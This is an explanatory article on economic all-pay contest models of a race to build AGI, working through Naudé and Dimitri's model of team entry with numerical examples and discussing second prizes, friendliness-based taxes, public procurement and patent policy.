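# All-pay contest models of a race to artificial general intelligence: who enters, and why there may be few rivals

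## The race to AGI as a contest in which everyone pays

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do almost any intellectual task at human level or above. Some economists treat the race to build it as an all-pay contest, in which every contestant bears its own costs but only the winner or winners get a prize. In August 2018, the economists Wim Naudé of Maastricht University and Nicola Dimitri of the University of Siena published a small mathematical model of such a race between teams, which can be companies, laboratories or states. Their paper, *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that only the most competitive teams take part and that there will never be many of them because AGI is hard to build.

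They defined AGI as an intelligence that nobody could tell apart from a human one and that could turn to any problem. They contrasted it with narrow AI, which learns one domain, such as chess or product recommendations, and cannot apply its skill to another. In 2018 they classed every existing system as narrow. General-purpose language models have since made that line much harder to draw. The contest models assume that there is a prize and a moment when somebody has won it, but they don't depend on exactly where the line falls.

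### Why the winner might take everything, and the losers lose their money

Naudé and Dimitri give two economic reasons to race. One is that the first team to build AGI would hold a "potentially world-dominating technology" and might use its lead to stop any rival AGI from appearing, a possibility they take from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The other is that an AI that made labor much more productive would be worth a great deal to its owner, because labor receives about two-thirds of national income in advanced economies.

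Only the argument about domination implies that the race is winner-takes-all. The argument about wages shows that the prize is big, but it doesn't rule out three companies sharing the market. Naudé and Dimitri think it prudent to assume, with incentives this large, that a winner-takes-all race is already going on inside the ordinary competition over AI products, but they don't claim to have shown that the race has a single winner.

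The "all-pay" part is easier to defend, because a laboratory pays for researchers and electricity long before anyone knows who will get there first, and it can't recover the money if a rival wins. Siegel (2008), in *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments*, uses research races as an example of contests in which firms make irreversible investments before they know the outcome. He also points out that some costs fall only on the winner. For example, a better prototype costs more to build and also commits the firm to spending more if it wins.

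In a pure all-pay contest, the loser recovers nothing. This is an extreme case, since real losers usually recover something. A team that comes second in a race to AGI may still have a very good AI system to sell, and Naudé and Dimitri later add a smaller second prize to their model.

### The parts of a contest

*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, starts from situations in which people fight over who will own something, using lawyers, bribes, weapons or research budgets. Most of economics instead studies people who trade things they already own. *An introduction to contests* similarly describes contest theory as the study of how people got, and how they keep, the things that standard theory assumes they start with.

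Corchón defines a contest as having contestants who each choose how much to spend, the cost of that spending, a prize, and a rule, which economists call the contest success function, that turns everyone's spending into each contestant's chance of winning. His opening example is an election in which two parties buy advertising and each party's chance of taking office equals its share of the total advertising. A party that buys 60 of the 100 advertisements wins with probability 0.6.

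The same rule applies to two research teams. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each team and each wants to maximize its expected profit, which is its chance of winning times 100, minus what it spends. A team's best response is the spending that maximizes its expected profit, given what its rivals spend. If the rival spends 16, the best response is 24, which gives the team a 60 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of 36. The rival's best response to 24 is then just under 25, and the adjustments stop only when both teams spend 25. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing only its own spending.

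A third, weaker team now joins the contest, and the prize is worth only 40 to it. The other two already spend 50 between them, so spending one unit would give the newcomer a 1 in 51 chance of winning, worth about 0.78 to it. Because that unit costs 1, the newcomer spends nothing, and the other two have no reason to change their spending. The contest therefore has three contestants but only two active teams, meaning teams that spend more than zero in equilibrium.

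The race differs from an ordinary investment decision because each team's spending reduces what the other can expect from its own. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) illustrates this with two people, Alan and Bob, who buy tickets. The number Bob buys changes what Alan can expect from any given number of his own. The same research project can therefore be a waste of money in a crowded field even if it would be well worth funding in an empty one.

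### A lottery or an auction

Contest theorists mostly use two rules for picking the winner. In a lottery (or Tullock) contest, such as the advertising election, more spending raises a team's chance of winning but never guarantees it. In an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins for certain. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, define it as a sealed-bid auction in which every bidder forfeits its bid, the high bidder gets the item, and chance settles any tie.

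If one team spends 60 and another spends 40, the smaller spender has a 40% chance of winning the lottery but no chance of winning the auction, where its 40 is wasted.

The lottery and the all-pay auction are connected by a single formula, which raises each team's spending to some power before working out the shares. With a power of 1, a team that spends 60 against a rival's 40 has a 60 percent chance of winning. With a power of 2 it has a 69 percent chance, and with a power of 10 it has 98 percent. Baye and colleagues note that as the power grows without limit, the highest spender becomes certain to win, and the lottery turns into the all-pay auction. The choice between the rules therefore depends on how much luck there is in research. The lottery is the better description if a modest laboratory can stumble on the decisive idea, while the auction is closer if capability follows reliably from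 the amount of computing power a team can buy. Reasonable people disagree about which of these AGI research resembles, and the two rules lead to different predictions about who enters.

The word "active" also needs a careful definition here, because teams in an all-pay auction can't settle on fixed amounts of spending. A team that knew it would lose would spend nothing. The winner would then cut its own spending to almost nothing, which would tempt the loser back in. Baye and colleagues show that in equilibrium each competing team picks its spending at random, with probabilities that leave its rivals no sure way to exploit it. They therefore count a player as active if it spends a positive amount with positive probability, even if it sometimes spends nothing.

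### From lobbying to laboratories

Contest theory grew out of the study of rent-seeking, which is spending aimed at capturing a gain (a monopoly license, say) rather than producing one. Corchón traces it to Gordon Tullock's work of 1967 and 1980 and Anne Krueger's of 1974. Many economists at the time assumed that contestants would together spend as much as the prize was worth. In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted 2008), Tullock objected that they need not, because average cost and marginal cost can differ. In the example above, each team stops at 25 because the next unit would return less than it cost, but the units it has already bought return an average of 2 for every 1 spent, so the two teams together spend 50 on a prize worth 100.

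Races in research and development were an early application of all-pay contests, and Baye and colleagues cite the economist Partha Dasgupta's 1986 work on technological competition as an example. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2009) gives a more general treatment, in which competitors can differ in their technology, their cost of capital and what they have already invested. These differences matter when comparing AI laboratories.

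Corchón observes that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop many lobbying contests, since they produce nothing, but might well subsidize a research contest. A race to AGI resembles a research contest, but Naudé and Dimitri worry about what the winner would produce.

Economists disagreed about how many firms stay in a research race well before anyone applied these models to AGI. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, most earlier studies, from Glenn Loury's in 1979 onward, predicted vigorous competition until a firm made the discovery. They assumed that a firm's past research had no effect on its present chance of success, so no firm could pull ahead. If past research does matter, a firm that falls slightly behind may give up, unless it has some way to jump past the leader.

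### The two claims

Naudé and Dimitri's conclusion that "only the most competitive teams will participate" is a mathematical result. It follows from their assumptions about what teams want and how spending turns into success, so the way to test it is by changing those assumptions and checking whether it still holds. Their conclusion that the number of teams "is unlikely ever to be very large" is a forecast. It depends on both the mathematical result and a judgment that AGI is hard enough to keep most would-be entrants out.

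Either claim could be true without the other. If fifty teams were equally strong, all fifty would count as the most competitive. A sufficiently difficult project might attract only two or three entrants even in a model where weaker teams are willing to compete against stronger ones. In a column for general readers, *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, the authors called a small field "a positive conclusion" because they thought that more competing teams make AI harder to control.

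### Four imaginary teams

A numerical example makes the models easier to compare. Suppose AGI is worth 1 to the team that builds it first, and each unit of research costs 0.01, so 100 units cost as much as the prize is worth. Four teams are thinking about entering. They differ only in their ceiling on success, the highest chance a team could reach with unlimited spending. The ceiling is 0.5 for team A, 0.4 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.2 for D.

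The last number is difficulty, which is 10 for all four. Difficulty lowers a team's chance of success at any level of spending, even when it has no rivals. In Naudé and Dimitri's version of the lottery, a team's chance of winning is

a × x / (b + x + y)

where a is its ceiling, x its own spending, b the difficulty and y the total spending of its rivals. Difficulty thus enters the formula like a rival that has already spent 10 units and never goes away. If A has the field to itself and spends 10 units, it gets halfway to its ceiling, a chance of 0.25. If B, C and D also spend 10 units each, A's chance drops to 0.10.

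In the race to AGI, the most likely outcome may be that nobody wins, whereas in Corchón's election somebody always takes office. If all four teams spend 10 units, their chances of winning are 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, which add up to 0.28. The other 72 percent of the time, the teams have spent their money and none of them has built AGI.

### Three ways to count the teams

"How many teams are in the race?" can mean at least three things.

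It can mean the teams whose expected prize would at least cover their spending if nobody else competed. Team B passes this test because, if it alone spends 10 units, it pays 0.10 for a 0.20 chance at a prize worth 1. In an all-pay auction, the test excludes almost no one. Siegel defines a player's reach, which in that setting is the most it could bid without paying more than the prize is worth to it, and any team that values the prize at all has a reach above zero.

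It can also mean the active teams, those that enter. A team that would break even alone may still lose by entering, because it may face rivals. When all four teams spend 10 units, B still pays 0.10 but its chance of winning falls to 0.08, so it would have done better to stay out. How much rival spending B faces depends on what the others choose, so we have to find an equilibrium to know whether B enters. Both of Naudé and Dimitri's claims are about entry.

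The size of the field can also mean the number of teams with a real chance of winning, though no equation sets the threshold for a "real" chance. Team D, with a 4 percent chance, counts as an active team, but an observer might reasonably leave it off a list of serious rivals. Lists of leading AI developers usually include only serious rivals, so they are hard to use as evidence about entry. If three laboratories could plausibly win and two hundred others are trying, the field is small when counted by plausible winners and large when counted by active teams.

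## Naudé and Dimitri's model: only the strongest team spends

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, team A is the only one of the four imaginary teams that spends anything. Team B spends nothing, just like team D, even though B's ceiling on success isn't far below A's. The result takes only a few lines of algebra and depends mostly on an assumption about what the teams want. Naudé and Dimitri published the model in *AI and Society* in 2020, with the same central proposition as in the 2018 working paper.

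### What the teams want

As before, a team that spends x while its rivals spend y in total wins with probability

a × x / (b + x + y)

where a is its ceiling on success and b is difficulty. Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, compares a constant of this kind to the house in gambling, which has some chance of keeping the prize. If A spends 40 and nobody else competes, A holds 40 of the 50 tickets in the draw and the house holds the other 10. But A's ceiling is 0.5, so even when one of its tickets comes up, its project succeeds only half the time. Its chance of building AGI is therefore 40 percent. The house wins the draw another 20 percent of the time, and in the remaining 40 percent A wins the draw and fails anyway.

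Contest theorists have studied such rules for other reasons. *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw* (Blavatskyy, 2010) derives from axioms a rule under which the contestants' chances of winning need not add up to one. Jensen points out that a contest that may have no winner is equivalent to Glenn Loury's 1979 patent race, where the constant b is the interest rate. A higher interest rate makes a discovery that may take decades worth less today, which lowers a firm's expected reward in the same way as a chance that nobody wins. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive eventually could therefore keep b in the formula and treat it as a measure of the teams' impatience.

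The more unusual choice is the objective. In most contest models, each contestant maximizes its expected profit. Naudé and Dimitri's teams maximize their chance of winning, subject to a break-even constraint, which requires a team's expected prize to at least cover its spending. The prize is worth 1, so a team whose research costs c per unit must satisfy

a × x / (b + x + y) ≥ c × x

More spending always raises a team's chance of winning, so the team spends as much as the constraint allows. Dividing both sides by x and rearranging gives the limit:

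x ≤ a/c − b − y

Naudé and Dimitri call a/c − b the team's competition coefficient. A team's best response is to spend its competition coefficient minus whatever its rivals spend, or to spend nothing if they already spend that much or more. (The working paper misprints this at one point, subtracting the team's own spending instead of its rival's, but the proofs use the correct version.)

Each unit of research costs 0.01, so A's coefficient is 0.5/0.01 − 10, which is 40. The coefficients of B, C and D are 30, 20 and 10.

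The coefficient is meant to summarize everything that matters economically, including a team's technology, its capability and the size of the prize. The prize has no symbol of its own, but it affects the coefficient through c, which is cost as a fraction of the prize. If AGI became twice as valuable, c would fall to 0.005 and the four coefficients would rise to 90, 70, 50 and 30.

### Why the second-best team stays out

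A team's competition coefficient is the level of total spending, including its own, above which it starts to lose money. When all teams together spend 30, each unit of B's research returns 0.4/(10 + 30), or 0.01, which is what the unit costs. A unit of A's research returns 0.0125 at that point, so A can afford to keep spending. Once A has raised the total to 40, a unit of B's research returns only 0.008, and B would lose money on every unit it bought.

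Suppose B starts alone and spends 30. A's best response is to spend 10, which brings the total to 40, and at that total B loses money. B cuts back to 20, so A expands to 20. B cuts back to 10, and A expands to 30. Then B gives up, and A spends 40. The teams in the model choose only once, at the same time, so these rounds are only a way of finding the spending levels that no team wants to change.

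Proposition 1 in Naudé and Dimitri's paper covers the case of two teams. If one team has the higher coefficient and that coefficient is above zero, the only Nash equilibrium is the one in which that team spends an amount equal to its coefficient and the other spends nothing. If neither coefficient is above zero, neither team spends anything.

A and B can't both be active, because A would want total spending to be 40 and B would want it to be 30. B can't be the only active team, because A would respond to B's 30 by spending 10. That leaves A spending 40, and B's best response to that is to spend nothing. Naudé and Dimitri make the same argument with a graph, on which the two best-response lines are parallel where both teams spend and meet only where the weaker team spends nothing.

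Their Corollary 1 extends the result to any number of teams. C and D can bear even less total spending than B, so adding them doesn't change the outcome. A spends 40 units at a cost of 0.40, wins with probability 0.4 and has an expected profit of zero. With probability 0.6, nobody builds AGI.

The algebra also gives the leader's chance of winning as a − c × b, which for A is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40. The team with the highest coefficient need not be the one most likely to succeed. Suppose much cheaper computing cuts D's unit cost from 0.01 to 0.002. D's coefficient rises to 90 and it becomes the only entrant, but its chance of building AGI is 0.18, less than half of A's 0.40. In this model, a team that can afford to spend a lot can keep out a team with better ideas.

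### Exact ties

Two or more teams can be active only if their coefficients are exactly equal. Suppose B's ceiling rises to 0.5, so that A and B both have a coefficient of 40. Any division of 40 units between them is an equilibrium. They could spend 20 each, with each paying 0.20 for a 0.2 chance of winning, or they could spend 39 and 1, or A could spend all 40 and B nothing. The chance that somebody builds AGI is 0.4 in every case, and the model does not determine which split occurs.

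The number of active teams is therefore undetermined too. If fifty teams tied for first place, an equilibrium could have anywhere from one to fifty active teams. Jensen proves that, under some standard conditions on costs, the equilibrium is unique when contestants seek profit under a rule of this type, so the indeterminacy comes from the teams' objective and not from the lottery.

Even in a near tie, the weaker team spends nothing. If B's ceiling were 0.499, for example, its coefficient would be 39.9, too low for it to spend. Real laboratories differ at least slightly in staff, chips and electricity bills, so an exact tie would be a coincidence, and without one "only the most competitive teams" means one team.

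Teams this close would also have trouble telling which was ahead, and the equilibrium requires that they know. Suppose B underestimates A and thinks A's ceiling is 0.35, which would give A a coefficient of 25. B then expects to be the only entrant and spends 30, while A expects B to stay out and spends 40. Both have made a bad bet, because A has paid 0.40 for a 0.25 chance of winning and B has paid 0.30 for a 0.15 chance. The model rules out such mistakes by assumption, but they seem quite likely in a real race over an unproven technology.

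### Does difficulty keep the field small?

Naudé and Dimitri go straight from this result, with a "thus", to their forecast that the difficulty of AGI will keep the field small.

We can easily check that step with the four teams. In the table below, difficulty rises by the same amount for all of them and everything else stays the same.

| Difficulty | A's spending | A's chance of winning | Teams that enter | Teams that could break even alone |
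|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 0.49 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.40 | 1 | 4 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 35 | 15 | 0.15 | 1 | 2 |
| 45 | 5 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As AGI gets harder, A spends less and is less likely to succeed, but it remains the only entrant until the race ends at a difficulty of 50. Making AGI easier doesn't attract other teams either. At a difficulty of 1, three other teams could run profitable projects if A didn't exist, but all three stay out.

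A common increase in difficulty lowers every team's coefficient by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Only the ranking determines who enters, as long as the top coefficient is above zero. Teams tied for first would stay tied and would all drop out at the same level of difficulty.

This may be too narrow a reading of "hard". Naudé and Dimitri use the ceiling as well as b to represent the intrinsic difficulty of the research, so a harder problem might mean lower ceilings. Halving all four ceilings gives coefficients of 15, 10, 5 and 0, and A is still the only entrant. Doubling everyone's costs has the same effect. A new obstacle might also affect one team more than another. If difficulty rose to 25 for A but stayed at 10 for the others, A's coefficient would fall to 25, and B would replace it as the only entrant. Difficulty can decide which team enters, or whether any team does,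 but it can't reduce many entrants to a few, because the model never has more than one entrant except in exact ties.

The number of teams that could break even without rivals, shown in the last column, does fall as difficulty rises. At a difficulty of 45, only A could do so. Naudé and Dimitri may have had this in mind, and it is sensible to say that the harder AGI is to build, the fewer organizations could viably attempt it. But that is a claim about potential entrants, and it would be true even if there were no contest.

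So the second claim doesn't follow from the proposition as Naudé and Dimitri proved it. The proposition implies that only one team spends whether AGI is hard or easy, so difficulty doesn't affect the number of competitors. This is also hard to reconcile with their estimate, which they support with patent data, that perhaps half a dozen teams could seriously compete. If those six teams had even slightly different coefficients, only one should spend. The forecast might still be right for some other reason. For example, a large fixed cost of entry could make harder projects attract fewer teams, but this model doesn't include one.

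### A leader that spends its whole expected prize

In equilibrium, Team A spends 40 even though it knows that B, C and D will spend nothing. It does so because it wants the highest chance of success it can get without losing money on average. A isn't trying to scare the others off, since all the teams choose at the same time and A would spend the same amount if it had no rivals.

The last part of that spending adds little to A's chance of winning. The first 20 units cost 0.20 and give A a 0.33 chance. The next 20 cost another 0.20 and raise the chance to only 0.40. A team that cared about profit would stop long before 40 units, and Naudé and Dimitri show that B may then enter. B's exclusion therefore depends on A's willingness to use the surplus from the earlier units to pay for research that returns much less than it costs.

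Some real organizations behave like this. Sports economists have long distinguished clubs that maximize profit from clubs that maximize wins. In *Goal! Profit maximization and win maximization in football leagues*, Garcia-del-Barrio and Szymanski estimated how Spanish and English clubs responded to one another's choices between 1994 and 2004. They found that the clubs' choices were closer to maximizing wins than profit, in both the short and long term.

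But wanting to win doesn't by itself leave only one competitor. Henriques Pereira and Lang (2025), in *Transforming talent into performance*, model a league of two clubs with an objective very close to Naudé and Dimitri's. Each club spends all its revenue on talent, as A does, yet two unequal clubs can both stay in business. If the clubs are equally good at turning talent into performance and one has a market 1.5 times the size of the other's, the larger club wins 80 percent of the time, and the smaller one still covers its wage bill. The smaller club drops out only when its market is half the size of its rival's or less.

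The two models differ in where the money comes from. Fans in Henriques Pereira and Lang's model like to see their club win, but they also like a close match, so a club that already wins most of its games earns little from winning more. This limits how much the larger club can spend and leaves the smaller one some room to compete. In Naudé and Dimitri's model of the race to AGI, the prize is worth 1 however large the winner's lead. If a laboratory's income came mostly from selling AI products during the race, and dominance brought diminishing returns, the football model might be the better guide, and a somewhat weaker rival could survive.

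A football club that breaks even collects its revenue every season, whereas an AI laboratory that breaks even in the model has a 60 percent chance of ending up with nothing. The laboratory breaks even only on average, and it will run the race once. Its investors must accept that risk for an expected return of zero. If they want more, we can raise the unit cost in the model to reflect this. For example, if A's backers insist on an expected return of 25 percent, its effective cost per unit is 0.0125 and its coefficient drops to 30. A would then tie with B, if B's backers were still content to break even. The return a team's investors require can therefore matter as much as how good its researchers are.

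The objective seems most plausible for a laboratory whose founders think it matters enormously who builds AGI first, and whose spending is constrained by backers willing to accept a low expected return. It's much less plausible for an ordinary company answerable to shareholders, who would question spending 0.20 to raise its chance of winning from 0.33 to 0.40. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, describe the importance of teams' goals, along with the possibility of a second prize, as a crucial insight of their modeling.

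A government that sees AGI as a matter of national security may well want to maximize its chance of getting there first. But the same motive makes it less likely to respect a break-even constraint, which keeps weak teams out. Without that constraint, a team that wants only to win would spend whatever it had. Suppose D is a state that will spend 30 units no matter what the others do. B and C still stay out, and A cuts its spending to 10, the most it can afford once D has spent 30. With two teams now active, D's chance of winning is 0.12 and A's is 0.10, so the chance that anyone builds AGI falls from 0.40 to 0.22.

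## Changing the goals, the prizes and the taxes in the same model

Naudé and Dimitri prove that Team A keeps the other three teams out by spending its whole expected prize. They then model a leader that wants profit, a second prize for coming close, and a tax on the winner. A leader that wants profit lets a second team in. The second prize and the tax change how much the leading team spends, and sometimes which team leads, but there is still only one active team.

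### A leader that wants profit

If A maximizes its expected profit and its rivals spend y in total, its best response is to spend

√((a/c) × (b + y)) − (b + y)

where a, c and b are A's own ceiling, unit cost and difficulty. For A, a/c is 50 and b is 10, so with no rivals it would spend √500 − 10, or about 12. When it only wanted to win, it spent 40.

B still wants to maximize its chance of winning. It can bear total spending of 30, so it now has room to enter. Proposition 2 in Naudé and Dimitri's paper gives B's spending as

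(B's competition coefficient + b)² × c/a − b

again with A's values for a, b and c. This comes to 40²/50 − 10, or 22, and A spends 8. Neither team wants to change. A's best response to 22 is √(50 × 32) − 32, which is 8, and B has already brought the total up to its limit of 30. C and D can't bear a total of 30, so they stay out.

B is now more likely to win than A (0.22 versus 0.10), even though A has the higher ceiling. A's expected profit is 0.02 and B's is zero. The chance that anyone builds AGI falls from 0.40 to 0.32.

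A profit-seeking leader would keep out some rivals but not others. Against D alone, A would spend its 12 units and D would stay out, because D can't bear a total above 10. Against C alone, A would spend 12 and C would spend 8. The most dangerous rival is one that is almost as good as A. If B's ceiling were 0.49, B would spend about 38 and A about 1, so A would nearly give up the race to a slightly weaker team that cared only about winning.

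The outcome here depends on the leader's goal. If A wants to win and B wants profit, A spends 40 and B spends nothing, as before.

A would do better if it could commit to its spending before B chose. Spending 30 in advance would keep B out and give A an expected profit of 0.075, compared with 0.02 when it shares the race. But the teams in this model choose at the same time, so A can't commit first.

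Naudé and Dimitri state this result backwards in the literature review of their working paper, where they write that more teams will compete if the strongest one maximizes its probability of success instead of its profit. Proposition 2 implies the opposite, as they correctly state in the working paper's conclusion, but the mistake remains in the literature review of the published version. It could mislead readers about real laboratories, because in this model a leading laboratory that cares only about winning deters more rivals than one that answers to shareholders.

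### A prize for coming close

Naudé and Dimitri's second prize is worth some amount α between 0 and 1 and goes to an advanced AI system that falls short of dominance. A team's chance of ending up with only the second prize is

d × x / (b + x + y)

where d is its ceiling for the lesser system. They assume that d is at least as high as a, because the lesser system is easier to build. A team that builds AGI gets 1 and nothing extra for the lesser system.

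A team's expected prize is then (a + αd) × x / (b + x + y). This is the earlier formula with a + αd in place of a, so the earlier result still applies. The team with the highest value of (a + αd)/c − b spends exactly that amount, and the others spend nothing (Corollary 2).

Suppose the second prize is worth 0.2 and every team has a ceiling of 0.5 for reaching it. This raises each team's a by 0.1, which raises A's coefficient from 40 to 50 and B's from 30 to 40. A therefore spends 50, and B still stays out.

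Naudé and Dimitri make two other claims about how a second prize affects the number of teams. In their literature review and conclusion, they say it will bring in more competitors. In their policy section, they say it will reduce the number of teams that can afford to take part, or increase investment, or both. Only the claim about investment follows from Corollary 2. The second prize doesn't make the race less affordable. At a difficulty of 35, for example, only A and B could break even without it if they had no rivals, and with it C could too.

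In one version of the model, a second prize does bring in more teams. Naudé and Dimitri note that several teams could obtain the second prize, whereas only one can win AGI, but in their formula B's chance of the second prize still falls whenever A spends more. If a team's chance of a near miss instead depends only on its own work, and equals d × x / (b + x), then with the same numbers as before all four teams enter, spending about 30, 15, 8 and 4. Each has a reason to do some research because its rivals' spending can't reduce its chance of a near miss. The chance that somebody builds AGI drops to 0.36, because A does less of the research and weaker teams do more.

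This seems closer to the actual AI business, where several companies can sell good systems at once. If so, the result in Corollary 2 that only one team enters depends on treating the second prize as something teams take from each other.

A second prize can also lower the chance of AGI in the original version, if it favors a team that is good at near misses. In an example without A and D, the second prize is worth 0.5, and the ceiling is 0.4 for B and 0.7 for C. C's coefficient is then 55 and B's is 50, so C enters instead of B. The chance of AGI is 0.25, compared with 0.30 if B ran alone with no second prize.

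### An error in the chance of success

Naudé and Dimitri conclude that a second prize makes AGI more likely. In the running example it does, but by much less than their formula implies. Equation 16 in the working paper gives the leader's chance of building AGI as (a + αd) − c × b. For A this is 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5, which would be a big increase from 0.40.

But a + αd includes the money value of the second prize, so it isn't a probability, and the formula gives A's expected winnings from both prizes. A's chance of AGI still follows the original rule with the original ceiling. At its spending of 50, that chance is 0.5 × 50/60, or about 0.42. A has the same chance of getting only the second prize, and a chance of about 0.17 of getting nothing. Its expected winnings are 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.42, or 0.50, which exactly covers its costs.

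The second prize therefore leads A to spend another 0.10 and raises A's chance of building AGI by less than 0.02. Most of A's gain comes from the chance of winning the second prize.

The same error leads Naudé and Dimitri to say that AGI is more likely than the lesser system if d is small enough, and the published version keeps this condition. With the correct formula, the ratio of AGI's chance to the lesser system's chance is a to d. Since they assume that d is at least as large as a, AGI can never be more likely than the lesser system.

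### Taxing the winner

Naudé and Dimitri's third change is a tax at rate t on the team that builds AGI. The winner keeps 1 − t of the prize, and its competition coefficient becomes

(1 − t) × a/c − b

Each team stops spending once the tax reaches 1 − b × c/a. That cut-off is 80 percent for A, 75 percent for B, 67 percent for C and 50 percent for D. A flat tax doesn't change the teams' order, so A remains the only active team until the tax reaches 80 percent.

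| Tax on the prize | A's spending | A's chance of building AGI | Expected tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 20% | 30 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 50% | 15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moderate taxes cut spending much more than they cut the chance of AGI. With a 50 percent tax, A spends less than half as much as before but keeps three-quarters of its chance of reaching AGI, because it cuts its least productive research first.

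The tax has this effect because it applies to the whole prize, with no deduction for what the team spent to win it. A tax on profit that refunded losing teams at the same rate would not change entry or spending, since a team that breaks even before such a tax also breaks even after it. Real company taxes fall between these two.

Naudé and Dimitri propose a variable tax rather than a flat one. The rate would depend on how friendly the AGI is, meaning how well it serves human interests. The government would score the system from 0 to 1, and the tax rate would be 1 minus the score, so a perfectly friendly system would be untaxed and the least friendly would be taxed at 100%.

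The main attraction of this kind of tax is that it can change who enters. Suppose A is on course to build a system that scores 0.5 and B one that scores 1. A faces a 50 percent tax, which lowers its coefficient to 15, while B's stays at 30. B enters instead of A, spends 30 and has a 0.30 chance of success. A flat tax of 50 percent also gives a 0.30 chance of AGI, but A is then the one that enters, and its system is less friendly. In this example, A loses its lead once its own tax exceeds 20 percent.

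Each team's friendliness is fixed in these calculations, but the tax is presumably meant to change it. Suppose A could raise its friendliness score from 0.5 to 0.9 by accepting a ceiling on success of 0.45 instead of 0.5. Its coefficient would then be 0.9 × 0.45/0.01 − 10, or 30.5, just enough to keep B out. Without the tax, A would have had no reason to accept the lower ceiling. Naudé and Dimitri don't extend the model this way, but this effect is probably the best argument for their tax.

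This policy would be hard for a government to carry out. Someone has to score the friendliness of a system unlike anything that exists, and the teams have to predict that score years ahead, while they are still deciding how much to spend. The government also has to collect the tax afterwards. Naudé and Dimitri think the winner may hold a technology that could dominate the world, and such a company might refuse to pay. The tax looks more workable if AGI makes its owner very rich but the courts can still enforce the law.

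In an article for general readers republished by the research institute UNU-MERIT, Naudé writes that a high enough tax would amount to nationalizing the AI, and that firms would be less inclined to cut corners if they feared losing their product to the state. In the model, though, a team that expects the tax to take the whole prize spends nothing, so the state would have nothing to take over unless it funded the research.

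### Taxes across borders

The calculations assume one government and a race inside one country. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge this in the published version, noting that governments already struggle to tax ordinary companies because of tax havens, loopholes and competition between countries to offer low rates. They think taxing AI would ultimately need global coordination, but that this is perhaps not urgent in the short term because a handful of countries do nearly all the advanced research.

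The example with four teams suggests that this is too relaxed. If A's country taxes AGI at 50 percent and B's country doesn't tax it, B wins the race, as it did when its system was friendlier. This time B wins because of the tax, and its system might be the worse of the two. An agreement is easier to reach among a few countries, but a single country that stays out can undo it if it has a team of nearly equal strength.

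A second prize doesn't have this problem, since one government can offer it to teams anywhere. Naudé suggests in the UNU-MERIT article that a single country or region, such as the European Union, could pay to deal with the risks while every country benefits. This is plausible for a prize but much less so for a tax.

### The government as a customer

Naudé and Dimitri propose offering the second prize through public procurement of innovation, in which a public body pays companies to develop something that isn't on the market yet. A government could offer to buy an advanced AI system that fell short of AGI and write safety requirements into the contract. The contract might, for instance, limit the system's autonomy or favor AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them. They add in their column that procurement could help pay the high sunk costs of research into friendly AI and spread knowledge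 of the technology.

They also argue for a more ambitious version, in which a coalition of governments such as the EU would lead a single large effort to build friendly AGI. They regard friendly AGI as a public good that one sufficiently large effort could supply to everyone, and they accept that their proposal would essentially mean nationalizing AGI.

*Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2021) describes the European procurement rules. Under pre-commercial procurement, which the European Commission introduced in 2007, a public body announces a problem and invites companies to propose solutions. It picks some of the companies to build prototypes, then picks some of those to produce a few finished units. The companies normally keep the intellectual property. If the public body wants to buy the product in quantity, it must hold a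 separate competition open to other firms. A newer procedure, the innovation partnership, lets the public body combine the research and the purchase in one contract.

The Commission recommends keeping at least two companies in the last stage, so that no single solution becomes dominant. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that procurement will reduce the number of competitors. A government that followed the recommendation would pay a second team to continue, even though only one would have remained in Naudé and Dimitri's contest model.

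Some evidence suggests that procurement can steer innovation. Naudé and Dimitri cite a study of 3,410 German cases from 2010 to 2012, which found that contracts with an innovation component raised business sales of new products and services by €13 billion in 2012, while ordinary contracts had no detectable effect. They also cite research on Chinese facial-recognition companies, which produced more software for both the government and other customers after winning contracts that gave them access to government data. The Chinese case shows that procurement moves AI toward what the buyer wants, which may be better surveillance.

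The 2021 paper also contains a model with an explicit level of ethics, e. A company with a more ethical project is more likely to get public funding. The government then pays it one sum if the project succeeds and a smaller sum if it fails. The difference between the two payments gives the company an incentive to invest. Suppose success is worth 1 to the company and its first small investments raise the chance of success by 0.8 per unit of money. It won't invest, because it would get back only 0.80 for every 1 spent. If the government pays 0.5 more for success than for failure, the return rises to 1.20 and the project goes ahead.

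Naudé and Dimitri call this model complementary to their work on the race, but it has only one company and no race. It also assumes away the conflict between safety and speed that makes people worry about racing. Money spent on ethics raises the chance of technical success as much as any other research money, and it also makes funding more likely. Taken literally, the model implies that the company would do best to spend its entire budget on ethics, and that nobody would need to pay for safety work because it wouldn't slow the company down.

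Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Directing Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Diffusion*, return to procurement because ethical guidelines for AI give developers little incentive to follow them. A contract can include penalties that a list of principles lacks. But it's unclear whether contracts would be large enough to influence companies racing to build AGI. One of the early European examples in the 2021 paper is a telemedicine system for intensive care that five hospitals commissioned in 2015 and 2016. A contract of that size wouldn't mean much to a company that expected to win the race.

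### Patents on an AI's inventions

Naudé and Dimitri's last proposal is to change patent law to make the race less risky, though they leave most of it to future research. If the owner of an AGI could patent all its inventions, the first team to build one might end up controlling much of the technology that came afterwards. They note, however, that some people doubt that AI will ever produce truly original inventions.

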